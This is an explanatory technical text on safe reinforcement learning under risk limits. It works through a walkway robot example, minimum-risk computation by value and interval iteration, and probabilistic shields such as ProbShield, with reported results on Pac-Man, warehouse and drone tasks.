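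$$10\,(0.95\,x_{2F} + 0.59\,x_{2S}) - (x_{1F} + x_{1S} + x_{2F} + x_{2S})$$

subject to

$$x_{1F} + x_{1S} = 1 + 0.40\,x_{1S}$$

$$x_{2F} + x_{2S} = 0.95\,x_{1F} + 0.59\,x_{1S} + 0.40\,x_{2S}$$

$$0.05\,(x_{1F} + x_{2F}) + 0.01\,(x_{1S} + x_{2S}) \le 0.07$$

with no variable below zero. The two equations state that the robot acts in a cell exactly as often as it finds itself there. The last line is the risk limit.

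The solution is x₁F = 1, x₁S = 0, x₂F = 0.125 and x₂S = 1.375. The robot moves fast in cell 1, and at each attempt in cell 2 it moves fast with probability 0.125/1.5, or 1 in 12. Its risk is exactly 0.07 and its expected return is 6.80. The best policy within the limit that always takes the same action in the same cell has a return of 6.76. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, make the same point in general: policies that involve chance can do strictly better under a risk limit. (The robot hurries in cell 1 rather than cell 2 because an early fall saves the cost of later steps, the oddity that Schmid and colleagues criticised.)

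This is hard to improve on for a small system. The designer gets the best policy before the robot moves, without training or exploration, and the policy uses the whole limit. If the reward is discounted and the risk is not, the best policy may have to depend on the past, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) note. On the walkway, for example, hurrying gains less reward late in a run than early on, but a fall adds the same risk at any time.

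The bigger difficulty is size, because the program needs a variable for every pair of state and action. Brázdil and colleagues cite an earlier method with formal guarantees, based on repeated linear programming, whose largest reported test had 752 states. Their own algorithm, RAlph, handled about 6.5 million, but without a guarantee. At each step of a run it does the following:

1. It uses the model to simulate possible futures from the current state and arranges them in a tree.
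2. Where the tree stops, it fills in estimates of the remaining reward and risk, which it has learned from earlier runs.
3. It solves a small linear program over the tree to find the action probabilities with the highest estimated reward within the risk limit.
4. It draws an action, observes the result and adjusts the limit. If the limit was 0.6 and the action had a 0.5 chance of failure, a robot that survives may take a further risk of at most 0.2, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

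The second step loses the guarantee because the estimates may be wrong. But when Brázdil and colleagues ran RAlph 1,000 times in each setting, its failure rate was always within the limit. In a maze with 1,136 states and a limit of 10 per cent, it failed on 0.1 per cent of runs. An older tree-search method without learned estimates failed on 65 per cent, and on 41 per cent with five times as many simulations per step.

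The largest maze also illustrates the case for a separate safety model. It is a 5 by 5 grid in which the robot can face four ways, so there are 100 combinations of position and heading. The full model has 6,553,600 states, or 100 × 2¹⁶, which sixteen pieces of gold would produce, since each piece doubles the number of states. The gold does not affect the traps, so a designer who wanted a guarantee could compute the exact risks on about 100 states and let a learner look for the gold.

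Direct planning is better when the whole model is accurate and small enough for linear programming. RAlph suits a complete model that is too large for that, if the user doesn't need a guarantee. A safety model with a separate learner is better when most states exist only because of the reward, or when the reward is unknown.

### One model for both purposes

A middle course is to let the learner use a model to look for reward while a shield keeps it safe. An ordinary shield may replace a dangerous action with a fixed fallback, such as stopping, which is safe but can leave a robot standing in front of an obstacle forever. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* instead chooses among the safe actions by looking ahead. At every step, it checks whether the learned policy would remain safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the Q-values of the nearby states,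 simulates further steps with the shield switched on, corrects the copied values, and uses them to choose the next action.

In one test, the robot learned to cross a small grid, and the experimenters then put obstacles across its usual path. With the ordinary shield, it stopped and never reached the goal. With the predictive shield and N = 1, it found a way round, taking on average 6 per cent more steps than the shortest route. Looking ahead slowed each step to 1.15 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.72 for a robot retrained on the new grid. In a second test, a closed gate opened at the third step. The ordinary shield did slightly better because waiting at the gate happened to be the best plan. If the gate had stayed shut until step 7 or later, going round would have been better.

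These grids have at most 49 cells, so the results show little about larger tasks, but the design is still instructive. The safety check uses only a list of possible transitions and a fallback controller, which the paper assumes somebody has provided. It doesn't use the simulated rewards, so a mistake in them can make the robot slow but not unsafe. The two purposes therefore remain separate even when the same learner benefits from both.

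### When the model is incomplete

A designer often knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and can then treat the environment as an opponent. Könighofer and colleagues describe how to remove the probabilities from an MDP and turn it into a two-player game, in which the shield allows an action only if no sequence of possible transitions can force the system into a forbidden state. This guarantee is absolute, but on the walkway the shield would have to forbid both actions.

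The other option is to estimate the probabilities from data, as Brorholt and colleagues do. Knowing the possible transitions helps because data can't prove that a transition is impossible. A robot that has never fallen in 300 attempts may still fall on the next one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) also consider a designer who doesn't know which transitions exist, but knows that each has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.01, the chance of missing a particular transition in 300 attempts is about 5 per cent.

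Listing transitions isn't practical for machines that move continuously, so the designer may instead assume that the dynamics are smooth. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. The method also requires a backup controller and an invariant set, a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. The paper proves a lower bound on the probability of staying safe if the learned model is properly calibrated.

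Mason and colleagues use an abstract MDP, which merges many states into one and replaces sequences of small movements with a single action such as "go to room A". Their robot collects flags in a building where cameras watch some of the doorways, and it must reach the exit undetected with a probability of at least 0.75. The abstract MDP records only the room or hall and the flags collected so far, which reduces the number of states from 14,976 to 448. Mason and colleagues drew 10,000 abstract policies at random, found 14 that met their constraints, and let the robot learn the details under three of those. All three learned policies matched the predictions of the abstract model. One reached the exit with probability 0.78 and an expected reward of 4.5 after 100,000 training runs. Unrestricted learning achieved only 0.72 and 4.01 after 20 million runs.

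But this guarantee applies only to a robot that has finished learning. At the door of room A, the camera detects a robot with probability 0.18 in the middle of its view and 0.06 at the edge. The abstract model contains only the 0.06, on the assumption that the robot will learn where to cross. Room A has one door, so a robot that visits it passes the camera twice. It escapes detection with probability 0.94² ≈ 0.88 at the edge of the view, but only 0.82² ≈ 0.67 in the middle, which is already below the required 0.75. Mason and colleagues acknowledge that suboptimal policies may violate the constraints. A cautious designer would have used 0.18, though fewer abstract policies would then satisfy the constraints.

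Finally, the designer may know little more than which states are forbidden. Geibel and Wysotzki's learner then had to discover the risk by entering those states, whereas Mazumdar and colleagues promise that, with high confidence, the risk stays within the limit during learning as well. Their cautious starting policy relies on the forbidden-state labels, the bound on the length of a run, and knowledge of safe actions, which have no chance of leading directly into a forbidden state, so the designer must already have a small part of a safety model.

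The table lists these cases roughly from the most knowledge to the least.

| What the designer knows | What else the method assumes | Who assumes it | What guarantee remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transition probabilities and the rewards | For linear programming, a small enough model | Brázdil and colleagues | The exact limit with linear programming, none with RAlph |
| The safety model only | Nothing about rewards | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) | The limit holds for whole runs, during and after training, with any learner |
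| The safety model, partly estimated | Ghosts behave as they did in smaller mazes | Jansen and colleagues | Risks are correct in the model for the next ten steps, with no limit on the whole run |
| Possible transitions, without probabilities | A fallback controller that is always safe | *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* | Absolute safety |
| Possible transitions, with probabilities from data | Enough samples of every action | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) | The limit holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent |
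| Smoothness of the dynamics | A backup controller and an invariant set | *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* | A lower bound on the probability of staying safe |
| An abstract model | The learner finds the best policy | Mason and colleagues | The constraints hold after training, but not necessarily during it |
| Labels of forbidden and goal states | A bound on the length of a run | Mazumdar and colleagues | The limit holds with high confidence |

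### What every method takes for granted

Every row assumes, among other things, that the labels are right. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that the camera software recognises an obstacle.

The system must also be able to identify its current state. If a robot can't distinguish cell 1 from cell 2, a separate risk for each cell doesn't help it. Finding the best policy in a model with partly hidden states is hard, and sometimes no algorithm can do it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest conservative shields that allow only some of the safe actions.

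The dynamics must also stay the same over time. A worn wheel may slip more often than it did when the designer measured it. Brorholt and colleagues explicitly assume a static environment. A designer can include change in the model, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step in any direction. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of the grid in either test.

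Finally, the simplified model must preserve the risk, and a designer can easily miss that it doesn't. Suppose cell 2 of the walkway actually has two lanes, one beside a wall and one beside the drop. The fast action has a 0.01 chance of a fall in the wall lane and a 0.09 chance in the outer lane. A designer watches many crossings, half of them in each lane, merges the lanes into one state and records the average, 0.05, which is the figure used in the walkway example so far. For a robot that moves slowly in cell 1 and fast in cell 2, the merged model gives a risk of 0.066, which is within the limit of 0.07.

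Now put the coins in the outer lane. The learner discovers them and soon uses no other lane. Its real risk is

$$0.017 + 0.983 \times 0.09 \approx 0.105$$

where 0.017 is the chance of falling in cell 1 and 0.983 the chance of reaching cell 2. The robot exceeds its limit by half, although the designer measured correctly and made no mistake in the calculation. The average of 0.05 applied to robots that used both lanes equally, and the search for reward changed how often the robot used each lane. The abstract MDPs of Mason and colleagues are open to the same error, because their merged transition probabilities are averages weighted by how often each original state is expected to occur.

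The designer can keep the two lanes as separate states, which doubles that part of the model, or give the merged state the higher of the two probabilities, 0.09. The second option never underestimates the risk, but it also rules out the same policy for a robot that stays beside the wall, where the policy's real risk is only 0.027.

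## Computing the risk from a known model and blocking risky actions

Suppose the safety model is correct and the designer knows its transition probabilities exactly. The designer can first compute the minimum risk of each state, which is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from there. If the minimum risk of the starting state exceeds the limit, no learner or shield can meet the limit. The designer can also use the minimum risk to judge single actions. An action's risk depends on what the robot does afterwards, and the usual assumption is that it will then behave as safely as it can.

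### Solving for the minimum risk

Write β(s) for the minimum risk from state s. It is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 at a goal that ends the run. In every other state,

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \beta(s,a), \qquad \beta(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s')$$

Here β(s, a) is the risk of taking action a and then behaving as safely as possible. A solution is called a fixed point because substituting it into the right-hand side gives back the same values.

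In cell 2 of the walkway, the fast action has a risk of 0.05, since the run ends either way. With the slow action, the robot falls at once with probability 0.01, or stays with probability 0.40 and faces the same choice again. If slow is the safer action, then β(2) = 0.01 + 0.40 β(2), so β(2) = 1/60, or about 0.0167. This is below 0.05, so slow is safer. In cell 1, the same reasoning gives β(1) = 0.01 + 0.40 β(1) + 0.59 β(2), or about 0.0331. Moving fast in cell 1 and slowly afterwards has a higher risk of 0.05 + 0.95/60, or about 0.0658.

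| Cell | Fast, then as safely as possible | Slow, then as safely as possible | Minimum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0658 | 0.0331 | 0.0331 |
| 2 | 0.0500 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |

Therefore, no policy can meet a limit below 0.0331. Crossing one cell fast and the other slowly has a risk of 0.0658 in either order, and crossing both fast has a risk of 0.0975. A limit of 0.07 allows the agent to cross one cell fast, but not both.

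Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the equation can have several solutions, and that the minimum risk is the smallest of them. If the robot has a third action, waiting in place without any danger, the minimum risk is 0, because a robot that waits forever never falls. But the equation for cell 2 becomes β(2) = min(0.05, 0.01 + 0.40 β(2), β(2)), and every number from 0 to 1/60 solves it. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) describe a remedy, which is to first search the model for states from which some policy never reaches the target, and set their values to 0. This search requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

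### Why the calculation can stop too early

Two equations are easy to solve by hand, but a real model may have millions. Linear programming can solve them, though Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call it inefficient in practice. Most programs instead use value iteration, which starts with a value of 1 in the forbidden states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. For cell 2, this gives 0.01, 0.014, 0.0156, 0.0162 and so on.

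After k rounds, each value equals the minimum risk over the next k steps, so ten rounds are enough if the designer has chosen a horizon of ten steps. Without a fixed horizon, the values keep rising towards the minimum risk but are always a little too low. This is a problem because underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it in a safety analysis.

A program usually stops when the values change by less than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the walkway calculation would stop after two rounds, when the last change was 0.0099, and give cell 1 a value of 0.0199. The true value is 0.0331, so the error is larger than the tolerance. A designer with a limit of 0.03 would wrongly conclude that a careful robot can meet it.

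Reducing the tolerance does not always help. Suppose the robot can also crawl. On each step, a crawling robot falls with probability 0.0000005, stays where it is with probability 0.9999, and otherwise advances. Its risk in cell 2 is 0.0000005/0.0001, or 0.005. But the first round raises the value from 0 to 0.0000005, so with a tolerance of one in a million, the program would stop there and report a risk 10,000 times too low.

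Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, demonstrated the problem with two widely used programs, PRISM and Storm. In a small example, the highest probability of reaching a certain state was 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both programs returned 0.7248. A tolerance a hundred times smaller gave 0.7497, but users could not tell from the output how far off either answer was. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular programs gave only such lower bounds, without a sound rule for stopping, until about a decade earlier. However, Hartmanns and Kaminski note that on most case studies value iteration converges fast enough to keep the error within the tolerance.

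### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration solves the problem by running a second calculation from above. It starts with a value of 1 everywhere except in states where the risk is known to be 0, and applies the same equation. These values fall towards the minimum risk, so the true figure always lies between the two. On the walkway, the first six rounds give the following bounds:

| Round | Cell 1, lower | Cell 1, upper | Cell 2, lower | Cell 2, upper |
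|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 1.0000 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.0199 | 0.0975 | 0.0140 | 0.0300 |
| 3 | 0.0262 | 0.0667 | 0.0156 | 0.0220 |
| 4 | 0.0297 | 0.0497 | 0.0162 | 0.0188 |
| 5 | 0.0315 | 0.0410 | 0.0165 | 0.0175 |
| 6 | 0.0323 | 0.0367 | 0.0166 | 0.0170 |

The program can stop as soon as the bounds are close enough. After round 3 the upper bound for cell 1 is 0.0667, so a limit of 0.07 is attainable. The program must search for zero-risk states before it computes the bounds. If the robot could wait and the program skipped this search, the upper bound for cell 2 would stay at 1/60 while the lower bound stayed at 0. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) states the general condition on the model under which both bounds meet, and verifies an implementation that uses standard floating-point numbers. A bound that the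 computer rounds in the wrong direction may no longer be valid.

Interval iteration can be slow. PRISM and Storm needed about 300,000 rounds to solve Quatmann and Katoen's small example correctly. For the crawling robot in cell 2, interval iteration would take about 100,000 rounds to bring the bounds within two millionths of each other.

Quatmann and Katoen's alternative, sound value iteration, obtains tighter bounds from each round. It separates runs that have ended within k steps from those still under way. For each starting state, it calculates the share of ended runs that reached the target. The highest and lowest of these shares bound the probability that a run still under way will reach it. For example, if a robot starts in cell 1 and always moves slowly, after three steps it has fallen with probability 0.0262 and is still on the walkway with probability 0.347. The share of falls among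 ended runs is 0.0402 when starting from cell 1 and 0.0167 when starting from cell 2. The total risk therefore lies between 0.0262 + 0.347 × 0.0167 = 0.0320 and 0.0262 + 0.347 × 0.0402 = 0.0402, a much narrower range than interval iteration gives after three rounds. On Quatmann and Katoen's benchmarks, the method was about 20 per cent faster on average.

Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and checks it. The program runs ordinary value iteration until it seems to have converged, adds a little to each value to form the guess, and applies the equation to it. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound. On the walkway, a guess of 0.034 for cell 1 and 0.017 for cell 2 becomes 0.0336 and 0.0168, so it passes. A guess of 0.016 for cell 2 rises to 0.0164, so it was too low, and the program must iterate further before guessing again. In Hartmanns and Kaminski's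 example, where the true probability was 0.5, a first guess of 0.47 failed and a second of about 0.524 passed.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider these three methods the fastest available and think none is the best overall. Their shield needs an upper bound that passes the same test.

### What a probabilistic model checker does

A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, is a program that carries out these calculations for a model the user describes. The user usually names variables, such as the robot's cell, and writes rules for how each action changes them, rather than listing every state. The user also specifies a question, such as which states have a minimum risk of at most 0.07. The program generates the states, searches for those with a risk of exactly 0 or 1, and calculates the risk for the rest iteratively. If the question involves a rule about the order of events,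 the program first combines the model with an automaton, as in the hospital robot example.

Having both upper and lower bounds also lets the program determine reliably whether a state meets a risk limit. The procedure in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) lists a state as meeting the limit only if every number between its two bounds does. After two rounds on the walkway, the bounds for cell 1 are 0.0199 and 0.0975, so the program needs a third round to decide whether the cell meets a limit of 0.07.

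Storm can also calculate with exact fractions, which would give 1/60 and 119/3600 for the two cells. Hartmanns and Kaminski warn that exact arithmetic takes much longer and so suits only smaller models. According to Könighofer and colleagues, computation time for a fixed horizon grows in proportion to the numbers of states, actions and steps, and current shielding methods can handle billions of states.

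Once the program has β(s) for every state, one more averaging step gives β(s, a) for every action. The designer can store these numbers in a table, so the shield only has to look them up while the robot moves.

### The Pac-Man and warehouse shields of 2020

Jansen and colleagues used a model checker in this way to protect a learner among other moving agents, such as Pac-Man among ghosts. The other agents' movements are the only source of randomness in the models, so the researchers first had to learn how those agents behave.

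They watched each ghost in small mazes and counted its moves. To reduce the number of observations needed, they recorded only Pac-Man's rough position relative to the ghost, such as near or far and north or south. Suppose a ghost at a certain junction, with Pac-Man near and to the north, went north 60 times, east 25 times and west 15 times. The model then gives these moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. In an earlier version of the work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to decide how many observations are enough.

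The safety model combines these behaviour models with a particular maze and records only positions and whose turn it is. On Pac-Man's turn, the policy chooses a direction and Pac-Man moves that way with certainty. On a ghost's turn, the policy has no choice to make, and the ghost moves with the learned probabilities. The forbidden states are those in which a ghost has caught Pac-Man.

For each possible move, Storm then computed β(s, a), the lowest achievable probability of capture after that move, over a horizon of ten steps. The shield allows action a in state s if

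$$\delta \cdot \beta(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} \beta(s,a')$$

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one available. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. Because the rule compares actions with each other, the safest one always passes, so the learner always has at least one allowed action. In critical situations the shield can fall back on the safest action alone. If the learner stops making progress, the shield can lower δ for a while, which needs no new calculation.

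To save time, Jansen and colleagues analysed each ghost separately and combined the risks as if they were independent. Risks of 0.1 from one ghost and 0.2 from another combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. This can understate the danger, because each calculation assumes the best escape from one ghost only. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, Pac-Man can run away from either ghost but not from both.

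The learner used approximate Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from a few features of the situation instead of a full table. Here the features were the distance to the nearest coin and two signs of a nearby ghost. Jansen and colleagues compared 300 training games with and without the shield:

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
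|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze. A game ends only when Pac-Man has collected every coin or a ghost has caught him, so the last column also gives the failure rate. Even with the shield, a ghost caught Pac-Man in 16 per cent of games in the smallest maze, in 60 per cent with two ghosts, and in nearly all games with four. In the largest maze, the score rose because Pac-Man survived longer and collected more coins. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding him.

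The second experiment involved fork-lift trucks in a warehouse with narrow corridors. The learner controlled one truck, which earned 20 points for each package it loaded and another 20 for each it delivered. Delivering every package earned it 500 more, and a collision lost it 500. All trucks have to pass the crowded area near the exit, so Jansen and colleagues computed the shield only for the crossings closest to the exit. Without a shield, the truck finished its task in 16 per cent of runs. With two shielded crossings it finished in 31 per cent, with four in 59 per cent and with eight in 71 per cent, and the average score rose from −186 to 420. Shielding more than eight made little difference. A designer can therefore avoid much of the computation by shielding only the most dangerous places.

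### Small risks that add up

Suppose the designer of the walkway wants a risk of at most 0.07 and uses a simple shield that allows an action if the risk of taking it and then behaving as safely as possible is at most 0.07. The fast action has a risk of 0.0658 in cell 1 and 0.05 in cell 2, so the shield allows it in both. But a robot that moves fast in both cells has a risk of 0.0975 over the whole run.

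Each check is correct on its own, but the figure of 0.0658 assumes that the robot will move slowly in cell 2, and nothing makes it do so. The check in cell 2 applies the full limit of 0.07 again, without counting the risk the robot took to get there.

The gap grows on longer routes. Suppose a route has 20 cells, each with a handrail that makes a slow crossing perfectly safe. Moving fast in any one cell has a risk of 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.07, so it is allowed every time. But a robot that always moves fast falls with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. In general, a threshold of 0.07 per action guarantees only that the risk of a run is at most 0.07 times the number of steps, and this bound exceeds 1 from 15 steps on. *RECREG* avoids this by giving each step its own risk budget. If the budgets of all steps add up to no more than the limit, the risk of the run also stays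 within the limit.

The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues has the same weakness. With δ = 0.5, it happens to work on the walkway. The shield allows the fast action in cell 1, where it is just under twice as risky as the slow one, and blocks it in cell 2, where it is three times as risky. This keeps the total risk to at most 0.0658. But on a walkway with ten such cells, the same δ would let the robot move fast in the first nine, for a total risk of 0.38, compared with 0.15 for a careful crossing. The rule allows this because a fast step increases the risk by a smaller proportion when more unavoidable danger lies ahead.

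Jansen and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that a sequence of bad choices could violate the safety requirement with high probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated the criticism in 2025, and Heck and colleagues made it the starting point of their work in 2026. Sebastian Junges co-wrote both the 2020 and 2026 papers.

Heck and colleagues also tested a version of the rule that compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio, on four models with three agents and three limits each. The agents exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. The worst case was a power-management task, in which the agent has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. With a limit of 0.01, an agent that maximized only reward had a risk of 0.479 both with and without the shield, because the shield never blocked any of its actions. The original rule was too strict, because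 in all four models some policy had zero risk. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the shield blocked every action with any risk. A walkway robot that could wait safely would have the same problem, because waiting would be the only action the shield allowed.

### Why a better threshold is hard to find

One possible repair is to assume the worst about later behaviour instead of the best. Jansen and colleagues mention this option and warn that it may leave no allowed action. On the walkway it does. If a robot moves slowly once in cell 1 and then behaves as dangerously as possible, its risk is

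$$0.01 + 0.40 \times 0.0975 + 0.59 \times 0.05 \approx 0.079$$

This is above 0.07, and the fast action has a higher risk, 0.0975. The shield would block both actions, although a slow robot can cross with less than half the permitted risk.

Könighofer and colleagues also consider allowing a risky action only if the robot has not already taken one. They reject this option because such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they restrict the robot for dangers it has already escaped. They choose the simple threshold instead and concede that a robot using it may exceed the limit.

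Heck and colleagues proved that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which any shield must either allow some unsafe policy or interfere with some safe one. Suppose a robot enters the north or the south corridor of a building with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe route and a route that always ends in a fall, and the limit on the risk of falling is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous route in only one corridor, whether north or south, has a risk of exactly 0.5 and meets the limit. A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must therefore allow the dangerous route in both corridors. But then it also allows a policy that takes the dangerous route in both and always falls. The shield can't distinguish these policies because its decisions depend only on the corridor the robot is in, not on what the robot would have done in the other.

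The conflict disappears when the risk limit is exactly zero. If the shield allows only actions that keep the minimum risk at zero, the run never reaches a forbidden state, and the shield blocks only actions that no acceptable policy would take. The rule of checking one action at a time comes from this setting and fails only when the designer extends it to limits above zero.

### What the per-action rule is still good for

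Recent shields still use it. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues allows an action if later actions can keep the risk over the next h steps within a threshold. It ignores earlier risk to keep the computation manageable. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers learning from previously collected data, also ignores earlier risk. When no action meets the threshold, both shields allow the best available action and any that come close to it.

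Such a rule guarantees that after every action that passes the test, the robot still has a way to continue with a risk no higher than the threshold. This is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the risk over the whole run. The rule suits a machine with a safe backup, such as a drone that can land at any time, if the designer wants to ensure that landing remains an option.

The rule can also prevent many accidents. In one of Heck and colleagues' drone-delivery tasks, the shield reduced the risk of the reward-seeking agent from 0.240 to 0.001 when the limit was 0.01 or 0.05. But with a limit of 0.2, it allowed every action, and the risk stayed at 0.240.

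Könighofer and colleagues found that a moderate threshold can also help a drone learn. Their simulated drone had to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5 per cent chance in each cell that wind would push it off course. They looked 20 steps ahead and compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 with no shield. Stricter thresholds led to fewer collisions, but the threshold of 0 forced the drone to fly round a building, which lowered its final reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, the drone could still fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the strictest shield or with none.

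## Keeping the total risk of a run within the limit

A shield that tests each action against the full limit can let the run's total risk exceed that limit, because the test doesn't count the risk the robot has already taken. To keep the total within 0.07, a controller has to carry information from one step to the next. It can do this by adding a number to the state, following a schedule of risk budgets, or keeping a record of the run so far.

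### A safety level in the state

The 2025 shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, called ProbShield in later work, adds a safety level q to the state. This level is the largest risk the robot may still take from that state onwards. It starts at the risk limit, so the robot on the walkway begins in cell 1 with q = 0.07.

At each step, the learner chooses an action or a random mixture of actions. It also chooses the safety level it will have in each state it might reach next. Let v_a be the probability of action a and α(s′) the level for next state s′. The shield accepts the choice if

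$$\sum_a v_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \;\le\; q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \ \text{ for every } s'$$

where β is the minimum risk or an upper bound on it. In words, the average of the next levels must not exceed the current level, and no state may get a level below its minimum risk. A forbidden state always has level 1, so every chance of a fall counts in full.

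Suppose the robot moves fast in cell 1. It falls with probability 0.05 and otherwise reaches cell 2, so

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95\,\alpha(2) \le 0.07$$

and its level in cell 2 can be at most 0.0211. This is above the minimum risk of 0.0167, so the shield allows the move. In cell 2, the fast action alone would need a level of 0.05. But the robot can choose it with probability x and otherwise move slowly until it is across, as long as

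$$0.05\,x + \frac{1-x}{60} \le 0.0211$$

This allows x to be at most about 13 per cent. At that value the risk of the whole run is exactly 0.07.

The robot can also use the same level in other ways. If it keeps a level of 0.0211 each time it stays in cell 2, it can move fast with probability 1/12 at every attempt, which is the policy that linear programming produced earlier. If it instead moves slowly for certain, its level after staying in cell 2 can rise to 0.0276, because a robot that has reached the goal needs no level. After three such attempts the level can be 0.085, and the robot may then move fast for certain. This level is above the original limit, but only about 6 per cent of runs reach it.

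Some earlier methods also added a number to the state, usually the safety cost accumulated so far. ProbShield differs by letting the learner decide how to divide the remaining risk among the states it might reach.

### Why the limit holds and how much reward it costs

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that depends only on the state and its level keeps the risk within the limit. If the robot has reached a forbidden state with probability r after n steps, the average level is at least r. The average level never rises, so r cannot exceed the starting level. This is true for every n and at every stage of training.

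The proof also requires that the robot always has an allowed choice. This is why the upper bound β must pass the test from the previous section, which requires that applying the equation to β raises none of its values. The robot can then take the safest action and give each next state s′ the level β(s′), whatever its current level.

A loose upper bound still keeps the run's total risk within the limit, but it reduces reward. After three rounds of interval iteration, the upper bound for cell 2 was 0.0220. Moving fast in cell 1 would then need a level of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0220 = 0.0709, so the shield would block it. One more round lowers the bound to 0.0188, which makes the move possible.

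If the shield uses the exact minimum risks, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. If it uses upper bounds instead, the lost reward goes to zero as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). If the limit on the walkway were exactly the minimum risk, 119/3600, any overestimate of the minimum risk from cell 1 would make the shield impossible to build.

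As the linear program showed, the best policy may need to be random to use up the whole limit. It may also need a memory, because the reward is discounted and the risk is not. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a robot moves fast in cell 1. If it then moves fast in cell 2 with probability 13 per cent on its first attempt and slowly afterwards, its expected return is 0.7914. If it instead moves fast in cell 2 with probability 1/12 at every attempt, the risk is the same but the expected return is 0.7912. The difference is tiny, but a policy that depends only on the cell cannot achieve the higher return. In the enlarged system, the safety level supplies the memory and the randomness becomes part of the action, so a deterministic policy is enough.

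### ProbShield in practice

This approach makes the choice at every step more complicated. A neural network needs a fixed number of outputs, but the number of allowed mixtures varies with the state and level. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore have the network output a preferred action, a second action and the next levels. If the preferred action meets the conditions, the robot takes it. If only the second does, the robot mixes the two, with as much of the preferred action as the level permits. If neither does, the shield uses a weighted average of the allowed mixtures. In cell 2 at level 0.0211, outputting "fast" as the preferred action and "slow" as the second produces the 13 per cent mixture.

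They tested the shield with the learning algorithm PPO on these tasks:

| Task | States | Risk limit | What is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | Using the fast download more than 20 times in 40 steps |
| Colour bomb, small | 81 | 0.05 | Stepping on a bomb |
| Colour bomb, large | 900 | 0.05 | Stepping on a bomb |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | Falling into lava |
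| Pac-Man | Over 100,000 | 0.01 | Meeting the ghost |

The Pac-Man maze is 15 by 19 with one ghost. The safety model leaves out the coins, as in the 2020 work of Jansen and colleagues. Their shield covered only the next ten steps, but this one limits the risk over a whole game of up to 1,000 steps. Interval iteration could still handle this model.

The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. In the colour-bomb and bridge tasks it reached the highest possible reward or came close. It learned only slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, except in the bridge tasks, where it had to find a way round the danger because the quickest route leads straight through it.

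The comparison included two standard methods. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty during training until the average cost meets the limit, while constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each policy update to meet the same limit. Both appeared to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward on every task. Since strict limits seem to slow these methods, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated the tests with a limit of 0.5. CPO then found the best policy on media streaming and the small colour-bomb task, though much more slowly than the shielded learner. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge on either. Neither method converged within a million steps on the bridge tasks or the large colour-bomb task.

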